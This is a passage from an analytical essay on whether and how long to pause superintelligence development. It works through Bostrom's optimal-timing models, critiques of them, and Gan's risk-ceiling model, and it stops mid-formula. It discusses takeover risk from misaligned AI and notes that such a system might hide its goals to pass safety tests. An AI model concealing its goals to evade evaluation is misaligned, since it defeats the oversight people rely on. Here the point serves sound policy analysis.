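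### How well the doubts about an explosion hold up

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed has weakened part of Naam's case. In September he could write that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. The doubling isn't necessarily runaway acceleration, since progress could settle at the new rate, but it is what one would expect if feedback were getting stronger. Garicano and Imas's argument is more compatible with the finding because it already allows for acceleration.

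Karthik Tadepalli (2026) offers the most direct challenge in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He asks whether progress could sustain itself with no additional chips or human researchers. This would require AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to use less and less computing power on the tasks it has already taken over. From recent data, he estimates that AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, but that its efficiency is on a "knife-edge". An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations.

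That figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, and uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, so it is not a firm forecast of even odds. It is still a good reason not to treat the absence of an explosion as settled, and a policy that would be disastrous in half of the simulations needs a very strong defence.

Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, agrees with Christiano that AI will soon automate AI research as it is automating mathematics. He argues that companies can check the results in both fields and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He also expects each automated researcher to do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow these researchers down. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson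 discuss breakthroughs that help only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An automated researcher with little computing power could test such an idea and wrongly reject it. Davidson nevertheless thinks that neither a shortage of data nor poor performance outside the laboratory would stop an intelligence explosion.

If automating AI research does not lead to an intelligence explosion, governments would have years to watch AI improve and could pause when it became dangerous, but they would need to know what was happening inside AI companies. Naam, Wu and Tadepalli disagree about how likely an explosion is, but all want better data, most of which belongs to those companies. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. A government that relied on his argument to decide against a pause would therefore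 have good reason to demand the data that could refute it.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor don't want governments to do nothing. They want resilience, which means acting now so that society can cope with developments nobody expected. To protect people from AI-written scam emails, for instance, they would improve email filters, browsers and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether a marketer or a criminal will send it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of resilience in their essay:

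- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the technical and policy skills that effective defences need;
- taking steps that help however AI develops;
- taking steps that help if AI remains under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies that keep powerful AI in few hands. These policies might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, they would concentrate power and deprive defenders of good tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that making powerful AI widely available could, conversely, release a superintelligence that nobody can control. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they add that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. They also warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may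 have to take extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective.

During a pause, existing models could continue to spread while defenders waited for better tools. If the pause were worldwide and verified, attackers would have to wait too, so this objection is much stronger against a pause that some countries ignore.

Ordinary regulation has worked well on some earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is self-driving cars, where regulators could take away a company's licence. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced automatic halts to trading. In both cases, regulators could learn from accidents that society survived. Regulators did much worse with social media, where researchers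 still disagree about who or what caused the harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because the true risk might be zero and research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The astronomers could safely wait for those measurements because they knew the asteroid would not arrive before 2032. Waiting for evidence about misalignment is safe only if the evidence comes before the dangerous system does, so this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies on the slow timeline they expect. They say they will keep watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks, since regulators might act too late if adoption is very rapid.

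### Late dates and other policies

People can expect superintelligence to be far off and still favor strict regulation. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that large language models alone won't lead to AGI. He still signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later he told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should review AI systems for safety before companies release them widely, much as it does with drugs. He was worried about misinformation and other harms from unreliable systems that already existed, and those worries don't depend on when superintelligence arrives.

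Smith expects AI to be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years, yet he sees little point in slowing down. He argues that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible. By his estimate, halving the pace of progress would delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks a complete halt is impossible because the advantages of building AI are too great. He also doubts that alignment researchers could keep up once an explosion began.

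Smith's dates are reasonable, but he dismisses the extra years too quickly. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, and even people who think alignment needs much longer would rather have five more years than none. Smith also assumes that a slowdown would end when the intelligence explosion began, but a waiting period would slow progress most then. He accepts that slowing down might help alignment researchers catch up if progress is steady, so people who accept Naam's argument should find a slowdown more useful than Smith does, though less urgent.

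People who expect a late date also have reason to begin preparing early. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, turns the Institute for Progress's call for low-cost preparations into specific measures. These include giving the US government's centre for testing AI at least $84 million a year and developing ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are being used without seeing private data. None of this verification technology is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on it. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND similarly advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, including on tools to verify agreements.

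Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040, unlike someone who expects it in 2028, can give those 50 people time to train others, test their methods and discard the ones that fail. But that person will lose most of this advantage if they oppose funding the work until superintelligence looks close.

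## How long it is worth waiting for safer superintelligence

Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and Plan A would delay superintelligence by about ten years. During either delay, people would die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom tries to work out how long a delay would be worth those deaths. Bostrom is the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) was an early and influential work on the dangers of AI. In his models, the best wait is usually months or a few years, most of it after the technology exists.

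Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation. A patient with severe heart disease may reasonably accept a high risk of dying in surgery, because refusing it also ends in death. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a world without superintelligence is like the patient who refuses surgery.

The models include only the interests of people alive now, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. They leave out future generations, along with what Bostrom calls "arcane" matters, such as whether the world is a simulation. He doesn't claim this is the right way to decide overall, but most objections to the paper begin with this restriction.

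### Launching now or never

The simplest model allows two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when

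(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom told a critic that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable", because the model leaves out many important things, including the option to wait.

### When to stop waiting

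In the next model, people have a yearly risk of death *m*₀ before launch and a much lower risk *m*₁ after a successful one. Safety researchers meanwhile reduce *P*, the chance that a launch kills everyone, at a proportional rate *r*. Someone who survives the launch can expect to live another 1/*m*₁ years.

For each extra year of waiting, an average person

- gains one year of ordinary life;
- gains *rP*/*m*₁ years, because the launch becomes safer;
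- loses *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁ years, because they might die before a launch that would have succeeded.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gains are larger than the loss. They are equal when

1 + *rP*/*m*₁ = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

Solving for *P* gives a stopping rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*r* + *m*₀)

In an appendix, Bostrom expresses this result as a formula for the best launch date. He also credits an earlier model by Binder (2021), which similarly weighs the risk of waiting against the risk of launching, but in terms of humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans.

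This example uses Bostrom's death rates, but the other numbers are invented and the arithmetic is not his. Let the death rates *m*₀ and *m*₁ be 1/40 and 1/1,400. Suppose a launch at the end of 2026 would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and *r* is 0.1, so the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year. At first, waiting adds 71 years to a person's life expectancy per year of delay and subtracts 17.5. The two rates are equal when the risk falls to 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. That takes ln(0.50/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, so the best launch date is mid-2036. Bostrom's table gives 9.4 years for almost the same case.

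The length of the pause depends on when the capability arrives, because nobody can launch a system before it exists. If the capability arrives at the end of 2030, the risk will have fallen to 34%, and the rule gives a pause of about 5.5 years. If it arrives at the end of 2040, the risk will already be 12%, and the rule gives no pause.

This assumes that safety research makes as much progress before the capability exists as afterwards. If it makes no progress until researchers have the actual system to study, the risk will still be 50% when the capability arrives, whenever that is. The world would then need to pause for about 9.5 years in either case.

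| Safety progress before the capability exists | Pause if it arrives at the end of 2030 | Pause if it arrives at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 9.5 years | about 9.5 years |
| Half the later rate | about 7.5 years | about 2.5 years |
| Same as the later rate | about 5.5 years | none |

The expected date therefore affects the length of the pause only to the extent that safety improves before superintelligence arrives. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were of little use for alignment work. Someone who thinks the same of today's models should want almost as long a pause if they expect superintelligence in 2040 as if they expect it in 2030. Someone who thinks today's research will carry over to later models has much more reason to find a late date reassuring. People who disagree about the date may also disagree about how much of today's research will carry over.

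The death rate Bostrom uses, 1/40 or 2.5% a year, probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8% of a world population of about 8 billion. The average person has around 40 years left but is unlikely to die in the next ten. If the death rate stayed just below 0.8%, the best wait in the illustration would be about 20 years, by which time the risk would be between 6% and 7%. The people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is between 9.5 and 20 years. On those figures, a pause might be worthwhile even if the capability arrived at the end of 2040.

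### Discounting and quality of life

Bostrom also considers people who value later years of life less. With a discount rate ρ, the threshold for launching becomes (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + ρ + *r*), which is lower, so people should wait longer. At a rate of 3% a year, the prospect of living another 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and that of living another 40 is worth about 18. In the now-or-never model, this cuts the highest risk worth taking from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as next year.

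Two other changes partly cancel out. People have more reason to hurry if life after superintelligence is better as well as longer, but more reason to be careful if each extra year matters less to someone who already has many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The table shows how each change affects how long it is best to wait when the initial risk is 50%.

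| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also matter less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety improves quickly, the best waiting time is nearly the same in all four versions, because the danger soon becomes small. When safety improves slowly, the best waiting time ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on how people value their future. Slow progress can be a reason to launch sooner, since waiting does little to reduce the risk and people die in the meantime.

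That last conclusion is hard to accept. In the bottom row, people facing 1% yearly progress would wait 4.4 years and then launch with a 48% chance of killing everyone. Even with 10% yearly progress, the risk at launch would be about 21%. If safety research were making almost no progress, most people would probably want to look for a different approach to alignment. The model leaves out that option because *r* is fixed.

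### Pausing once the technology exists

The rate *r* is unlikely to stay constant. Like Amodei, Bostrom thinks researchers learn most from systems close to the dangerous ones. Once the capability exists, they can also use it in their work, so he expects rapid progress that slows as they solve the easier problems. He assumes that risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. At these rates, the risk nearly halves in the first 16 months.

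The next table shows the best pause if risk also falls by 10% a year before the capability arrives. "Initial risk" is the danger of launching now, if that were possible.

| Years until the capability exists | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 1.3 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 1.0 year | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

A later arrival again shortens the pause, because researchers have made more safety progress by then. But the pause lengths depend heavily on guesses. Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years appear throughout Bostrom's results because he assumes progress slows at those points. He explains why progress should be fastest at first, but he has no data on how long each stage will last. Kokotajlo, who thinks even a year of safety work probably wouldn't be enough, would put those points much later.

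Bostrom then asks what people should do if they can also make the capability arrive sooner. If the initial risk is 50% and safety progresses by 10% a year before the capability arrives, the best launch date is about four years from now, whether the capability would otherwise take 5, 10 or 20 years. The best strategy is to build it as fast as possible and then pause for about four years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In this model, someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 has more reason to speed up development than someone who expects it in 2030.

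Unlike Aschenbrenner's argument for speed, this one would apply even if there were no rival. It depends on people pausing once they have the capability, and competitors may not let them. The advice also changes when the danger is greater. If the initial risk is 95% and the capability is five years away, the best policy in the model is not to accelerate, and then to pause for 4.5 years once the capability arrives. Bostrom thinks it would be harder for people to change the date the capability arrives than to choose how long to pause afterwards.

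The best length for a pause could also change once it begins. Waiting would become more dangerous if near-superintelligent AI made war or engineered diseases more likely, but a much longer pause would be worthwhile if the AI led to treatments for ageing. Suppose the capability exists today, the initial risk is 50%, and risk falls by 5% a year in the five-year stage. If ordinary death rates then dropped to one in 1,400 a year, the best pause would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. Plan A includes a similar hope, and Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035, before the second pause. Bostrom doubts that deaths would fall so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people.

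### Letting test results decide

Developers can't adjust a fixed pause in response to what researchers learn during it. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that when the system first exists, nobody knows where its risk falls between 1% and 99%. Researchers test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

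Testing can shorten or lengthen the wait. In one scenario it cuts the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another it lengthens the pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduces the risk from 20% to 17%. The overall benefit is positive but below 4% in all eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

He also assumes that a dangerous system is more likely than a safe one to fail a test. That may not hold for a misaligned AI that hides its goals, which weakens the case for ending a pause when a system passes. A failed test would still be a good reason to extend the pause.

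### Future generations

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka of LessWrong objected that the paper gives no weight to the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. He compared its moral view to that of someone willing to kill anyone who stood between them and a longer life. He also argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on very slim chances of immortality.

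Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold this view as a complete theory. He thinks it may deserve some influence alongside others, and that it is useful to work out what it implies on its own. He added that governments seem to care much more about their present citizens than about everyone who might live in the future. Habryka answered that people who care less about future generations can still care a great deal about extinction, and gave climate policy and nuclear waste as examples of planning for people not yet born.

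Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's model to see how much a little concern for later generations would change the best launch date. He supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the launch safer. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years. In the illustration where the risk starts at 50%, the same sacrifice would move the launch from mid-2036 to around the end of 2046 and cut the risk from 19% to about 7%. A pause would then be worthwhile whether the capability arrived in 2030 or in 2040.

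Binder's model goes all the way to the other view, since its only aim is for humanity to survive and achieve its potential. The individual death rate drops out, and what matters is *h*, the yearly chance that something other than AI causes extinction. As Bostrom summarises Binder's condition, people should wait until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to *h*. If that means the rate at which the chance of a safe launch improves, the condition is

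*rP*/(1 − *P*) = *h*, or *P* = *h* / (*r* + *h*)

This is almost the same rule, but with a much smaller *h*. If *h* is 0.1% a year, the illustrative threshold falls from 19% to about 1%, and the best launch date moves from mid-2036 to early 2066. That would mean a pause of about 35 years if the capability arrived at the end of 2030, or 25 years if it arrived at the end of 2040. If *h* were 1% a year, the threshold would be 9% and the launch date around the start of 2044. Whether future people are counted can therefore change the length of the pause more than whether the capability arrives in 2030 or 2040.

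A high extinction risk from causes other than AI would be a reason to hurry even for someone who cares mostly about future generations. Aschenbrenner, who later argued that America should race to superintelligence, wrote a paper on this in 2020 and revised it with the economist Philip Trammell. According to Bostrom's summary, the 2020 version suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing disaster. Faster growth could shorten this period and raise humanity's chance of long-term survival.

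This argument depends on whether the danger comes from the passage of time or from progress itself. Suppose a dangerous period lasts 20 years, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The total risk is about 18%, and getting through it in 10 years would reduce the risk to less than 10%. If the danger instead comes from 20 new inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, developing them twice as fast leaves the total risk at about 18%, or raises it if people have less time to make each one safe.

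Nuclear war is mostly the first kind of danger, and launching superintelligence is mostly the second. Launching it sooner therefore helps only if the added protection against other dangers would outweigh the loss of safety research.

### Consent and fairness

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out what the patient wants. People want to live in a world they understand, and they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A count of life-years captures little of this.

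Bostrom had considered the first of these wishes and expects its effects to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better, and noted that most people already don't understand most technology.

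His answer about families is reasonable, but many people alive today also want humanity to continue, and that wish has no obvious counterpart that favours an earlier launch. A calculation meant to serve their interests should include that wish.

On consent, Bostrom said that he was analysing the consequences of different choices, not saying who should make them. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a company in acting on the result. A patient who accepts surgery risks only their own life, while launching superintelligence would risk everyone's, including those of people who would have refused.

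The best launch date also varies from person to person. Under the stopping rule, someone who expects to live 10 more years should accept a risk of almost 50%, which in the illustration means launching almost immediately. Someone who expects to live 70 more years should wait until the risk is about 12%, which takes more than 14 years. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a government that prioritizes the worst off should therefore choose an earlier date. He rejects the opposing view that life beyond about 70 adds little. In one study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

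His argument for giving priority to the worst off works only if the benefits reach them. One commenter asked what would happen if the rich kept the new treatments for themselves. Suppose only 1% of people received an extra 1,360 years and everyone else kept their 40. Average life expectancy would be about 54 years, and the highest risk worth taking in the now-or-never model would fall from 97% to about 25%. Poor people would be accepting a risk of death mostly for the benefit of the rich.

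Another critic compared a 97% chance of killing everyone with a plan that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years of life each. The two are equally good under the model, yet almost anyone would call the plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people differently from allowing technology to develop, and that the plan would produce very unequal outcomes. Both points rely on considerations the model leaves out, so they support the critic's view that life expectancy alone can't decide the question.

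The model also includes no outcome worse than death. The commenter cousin_it argued that an AI aligned only to the powerful could leave everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse. If so, a launch could do more harm than the models include, and waiting would be worth more. Safety research would reduce this danger only if it also dealt with who controls the AI.

### Pauses that fail or never end

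Bostrom warns that even if a pause would be worthwhile in theory, governments could carry it out badly. If the pause came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI work into secret military projects. Two of his other worries also apply to Plan A. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, making progress more explosive afterwards, and enforcement might require controls that later helped an authoritarian government.

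A commenter replied that several of these describe pauses that failed, and that a well-designed pause would also restrict chips and algorithms. This answers the worry about explosive progress well, but stricter rules would need more enforcement, which adds to the worry about control.

Bostrom also fears that a temporary pause could become permanent. He compares the risk to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger feels close and the benefits distant, so people postpone the launch again. The people in charge may also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, and so prefer to wait. By the time their preferred date arrives, others who also want to wait may have replaced them. He thinks a permanent pause is most likely under a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, since competition would otherwise probably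 end the delay.

The stopping rule doesn't by itself produce endless delay. Someone who repeated the illustrative calculation in 2032 would find that the risk had fallen and would get the same launch date, mid-2036. But if regulators set a fixed standard, such as a risk below 1%, and research stalled at 5%, the pause would never end. Under Bostrom's basic rule, the launch would go ahead at any risk below 97% once research stalled, because waiting longer would not make anyone safer. Governments would probably want something between these two rules, such as a standard that they had to review and defend at regular intervals.

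On a person-affecting view, even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can cancel out its benefit. In the illustrative case where the capability arrives at the end of 2030, launching immediately gives people a life expectancy of about 931 years, and pausing for 5.5 years raises it to about 989. If the pause never ended, life expectancy would be 40 years. The pause therefore has no net benefit if the chance of it becoming permanent is just over 6%.

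A pause that is too long does much less harm than a permanent one. If it lasted 11 years, twice the ideal length, life expectancy would be about 955 years, still higher than with no pause. Someone who shares Bostrom's values should therefore worry more about making sure the pause can end than about choosing exactly the right length. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should be less afraid of a permanent ban, because people could later change their minds and lift it, but could not reverse extinction.

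## Whether safety research can finish within the lead over rivals

In Bostrom's models, people wait for as long as waiting is worthwhile. A country that pauses alone may have to end its pause sooner because a rival is catching up.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how productive safety research would have to be to finish in time. Gan imagines a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below a monthly ceiling, to guard against losing control of AI. To guard against losing the lead over rivals, the regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a set number of months late.

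Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it is high, a short delay brings the risk under the ceiling, but if it is low, that could take years. Nobody has measured safety productivity, and the regulator has to make its promises before knowing what it is.

### How the model works

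The model covers the period from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In it, an AI company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50% of this power for research that makes AI more capable, 45% for customers and 5% for safety research. Better AI also speeds up capability research, which is ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same computing power.

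Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that makes every later model less dangerous. Running a model is risky for as long as it runs, because each month gives it another chance to act against its developers' intentions. Gan calls this state hazard. Moving to a stronger model is also risky, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. He calls this step hazard. The total risk per month is

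hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Each time *S* grows by about 0.69, which is ln 2, the hazard halves.

A company that develops AI more slowly takes the same steps over more months. The total step hazard stays the same, but the company runs dangerous models for longer, so slowing down without learning anything can make a catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's examples, a company cuts capability research to 7.7% of its computing power and reaches TED-AI a year late. If its safety research achieves nothing, the slowdown raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A long waiting period before companies can use new models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

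Giving safety research more computing power speeds it up less than proportionally. Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety progress needs no dedicated computing power, since researchers also learn by watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. If a company raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 100%, a twentyfold increase, safety research goes only about 2.7 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20).

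### Seventeen months of safety work

In Gan's scenario, takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows a delay of 12 months. Researchers therefore have at most 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. At this rate, people would lose control after about eleven days on average. The hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, which is roughly a 4.8% monthly chance of catastrophe from three leading companies together.

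Reducing its hazard that much means halving it about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months (calculated from unrounded figures), which fits within 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the work would take more than 34 months. If its productivity is below about 0.57 (17.2/30) of what Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises, however it arranges the work.

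Even 0.57 is too low in practice, because it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore describes a workable policy he calls learn-then-replay. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5% of the total to go as fast as planned, and the company puts the rest into safety.

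This policy keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan doesn't know whether any policy would work. The table shows how these limits change with the length of the allowed delay. The 12-month row is from Gan, and the other rows come from applying his formulas to different delays with everything else unchanged.

| Delay the lead allows | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
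|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The 12-month row matches the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up without learning from new American models. If China could still steal or copy them, the rows for 4 and 8 months would apply. With a four-month lead, learn-then-replay narrowly fails even if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.

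At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the chance under the policy is 2%. Under the policy, customers lose 13% of the value of the AI services they would have received over five years.

That percentage is small mainly because AI services become so much more valuable after takeoff. Under this policy, customers get nothing for the first 30 months. A company without customers for that long could hardly keep doubling its computing power every six months, yet the policy relies on that growth. Gan acknowledges that in his model, computing power grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does.

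Better evidence about safety productivity would greatly reduce the loss from the promises. If the regulator knew that productivity was at least as high as assumed, the company could work exclusively on safety for only 7.5 months and then give customers about 39% of its computing power. The loss over five years would fall to 4.1%, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8% instead of 2%.

### How far to trust the figures

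Gan's inputs are estimates based on judgement. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% risk and the year China would need to catch up come from the AI Futures Project. The group said it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment was, and gave its takeoff and risk figures "for the sake of example".

Gan's value for safety productivity also comes from that example. The group guessed that a well-run system of risk limits could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later risk, so a year removes about two thirds.

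Learn-then-replay needs a reduction of more than a hundredfold, or nearly seven halvings. In Gan's model, the seventh halving is as easy as the first, but a guess about the first year of work is weak evidence for that, because researchers may solve the easy problems early and then get stuck. Kokotajlo has particular reason to doubt such steady progress, since he expects developers to have to redo training runs and change methods several times.

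The promises would be easier to keep if AI were less dangerous and the ceiling stayed where it was. With a 25% risk at full speed, the final model would be about 12 times too dangerous instead of 57, and the minimum productivity would be about 0.35 instead of 0.57. Gan got 0.57 when he repeated his calculations with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion to the risk.

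A monthly ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 77%. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and a contributor to *AI 2040*, has estimated, without a formal model, how much a lead would reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. He puts the overall risk at around 40%. If Anthropic were three months ahead and used its lead to build AI more carefully, he thinks the risk would still be perhaps 20%. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well, would make it substantially lower, but he gives no figure and doesn't expect any company to have such a lead.

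At Gan's rate of progress, three months with all computing power devoted to safety research would roughly halve the later hazard, reducing a 40% risk to about 22%. Greenblatt's estimate is similar, but this may be a coincidence, since Greenblatt was describing a somewhat different situation.

Over two years, Gan's rate would reduce the same risk to less than 1%. Greenblatt's "substantially lower" is a much weaker claim, and he has good reason to be cautious. He doubts that current methods would work on AI far beyond human ability, which automated research might produce quickly. If he is right, some of what researchers learn from early models will stop being useful. Gan finds that if half of this knowledge is lost by the end of takeoff, learn-then-replay needs a productivity of 1.07, so it fails even at the productivity he assumes.

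### When to use the time

When a pause should start also depends on how much early safety knowledge carries over. Gan compares 12-month pauses that begin at different points in takeoff and shift the freed research computing power to safety. After each pause, the company resumes its original schedule a year late.

| Productivity of safety research by the end of takeoff | Knowledge that carries over | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall in risk at the best start |
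|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if better models make safety research more productive and much of the earlier knowledge is lost. Even then, starting at month 9 reduces the risk by only three percentage points more than starting at month 0. Bostrom, who expects safety research to go fastest once the technology exists, puts most of his pause after that point.

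Starting a pause too late can be much worse than starting it too early. In Gan's main scenario, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of takeoff. A pause that begins after about month 16.7 raises the total risk, because the company spends a year running a model that is already very dangerous, and little development remains for the pause to make safer. A regulator unsure how far takeoff has progressed would generally do better to err on the early side.

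A monthly ceiling can complicate this advice. In the case from the bottom row, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, both promises can be kept only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8, so the regulator would have little more than two months in which to start it. If the pause starts earlier, 12 months of research doesn't protect the final models well enough. If it starts later, the company has already exceeded the ceiling.

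Month 0 in the model is when the Automated Coder arrives. Gan's results therefore support pausing when AI can take over software engineering, but are much less relevant to pausing in December 2026. In August, the AI Futures Project was confident that aggressive pacing would be good from about the arrival of the Automated Coder. Some members thought that starting at once would clearly be good, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. They disagreed partly because their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. The group now wants a pause as soon as possible.

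### One chance or a rehearsal

A pause also needs political support, which Gan's model leaves out. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that any willingness to pause would be "much more impactful later on", when clear evidence of AI's abilities would also create more political momentum. He worried that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the chance of a later one. He gave this as one reason for not signing the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

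Holly Elmore, who campaigns with PauseAI, replied that Shulman had told her he meant pauses by a single country or company, which her group doesn't advocate. Shulman said in the interview that he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. But he also ranked an early pause well below alignment research and better government oversight, so Elmore's correction answers only part of his argument.

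Her other reply is that nobody can time a political demand so precisely, and that people who want a pause at any point have to start asking for it now. She expects the idea to become more popular as it becomes more familiar. If an AI system then causes a frightening accident, people will call for a pause only if they already think of it as a possible response.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an early pause does an amount of good *E*, counting its costs, and a later one would do *L*. An early pause lowers the chance of getting the later one from *q* to *q*′. It is still worthwhile if

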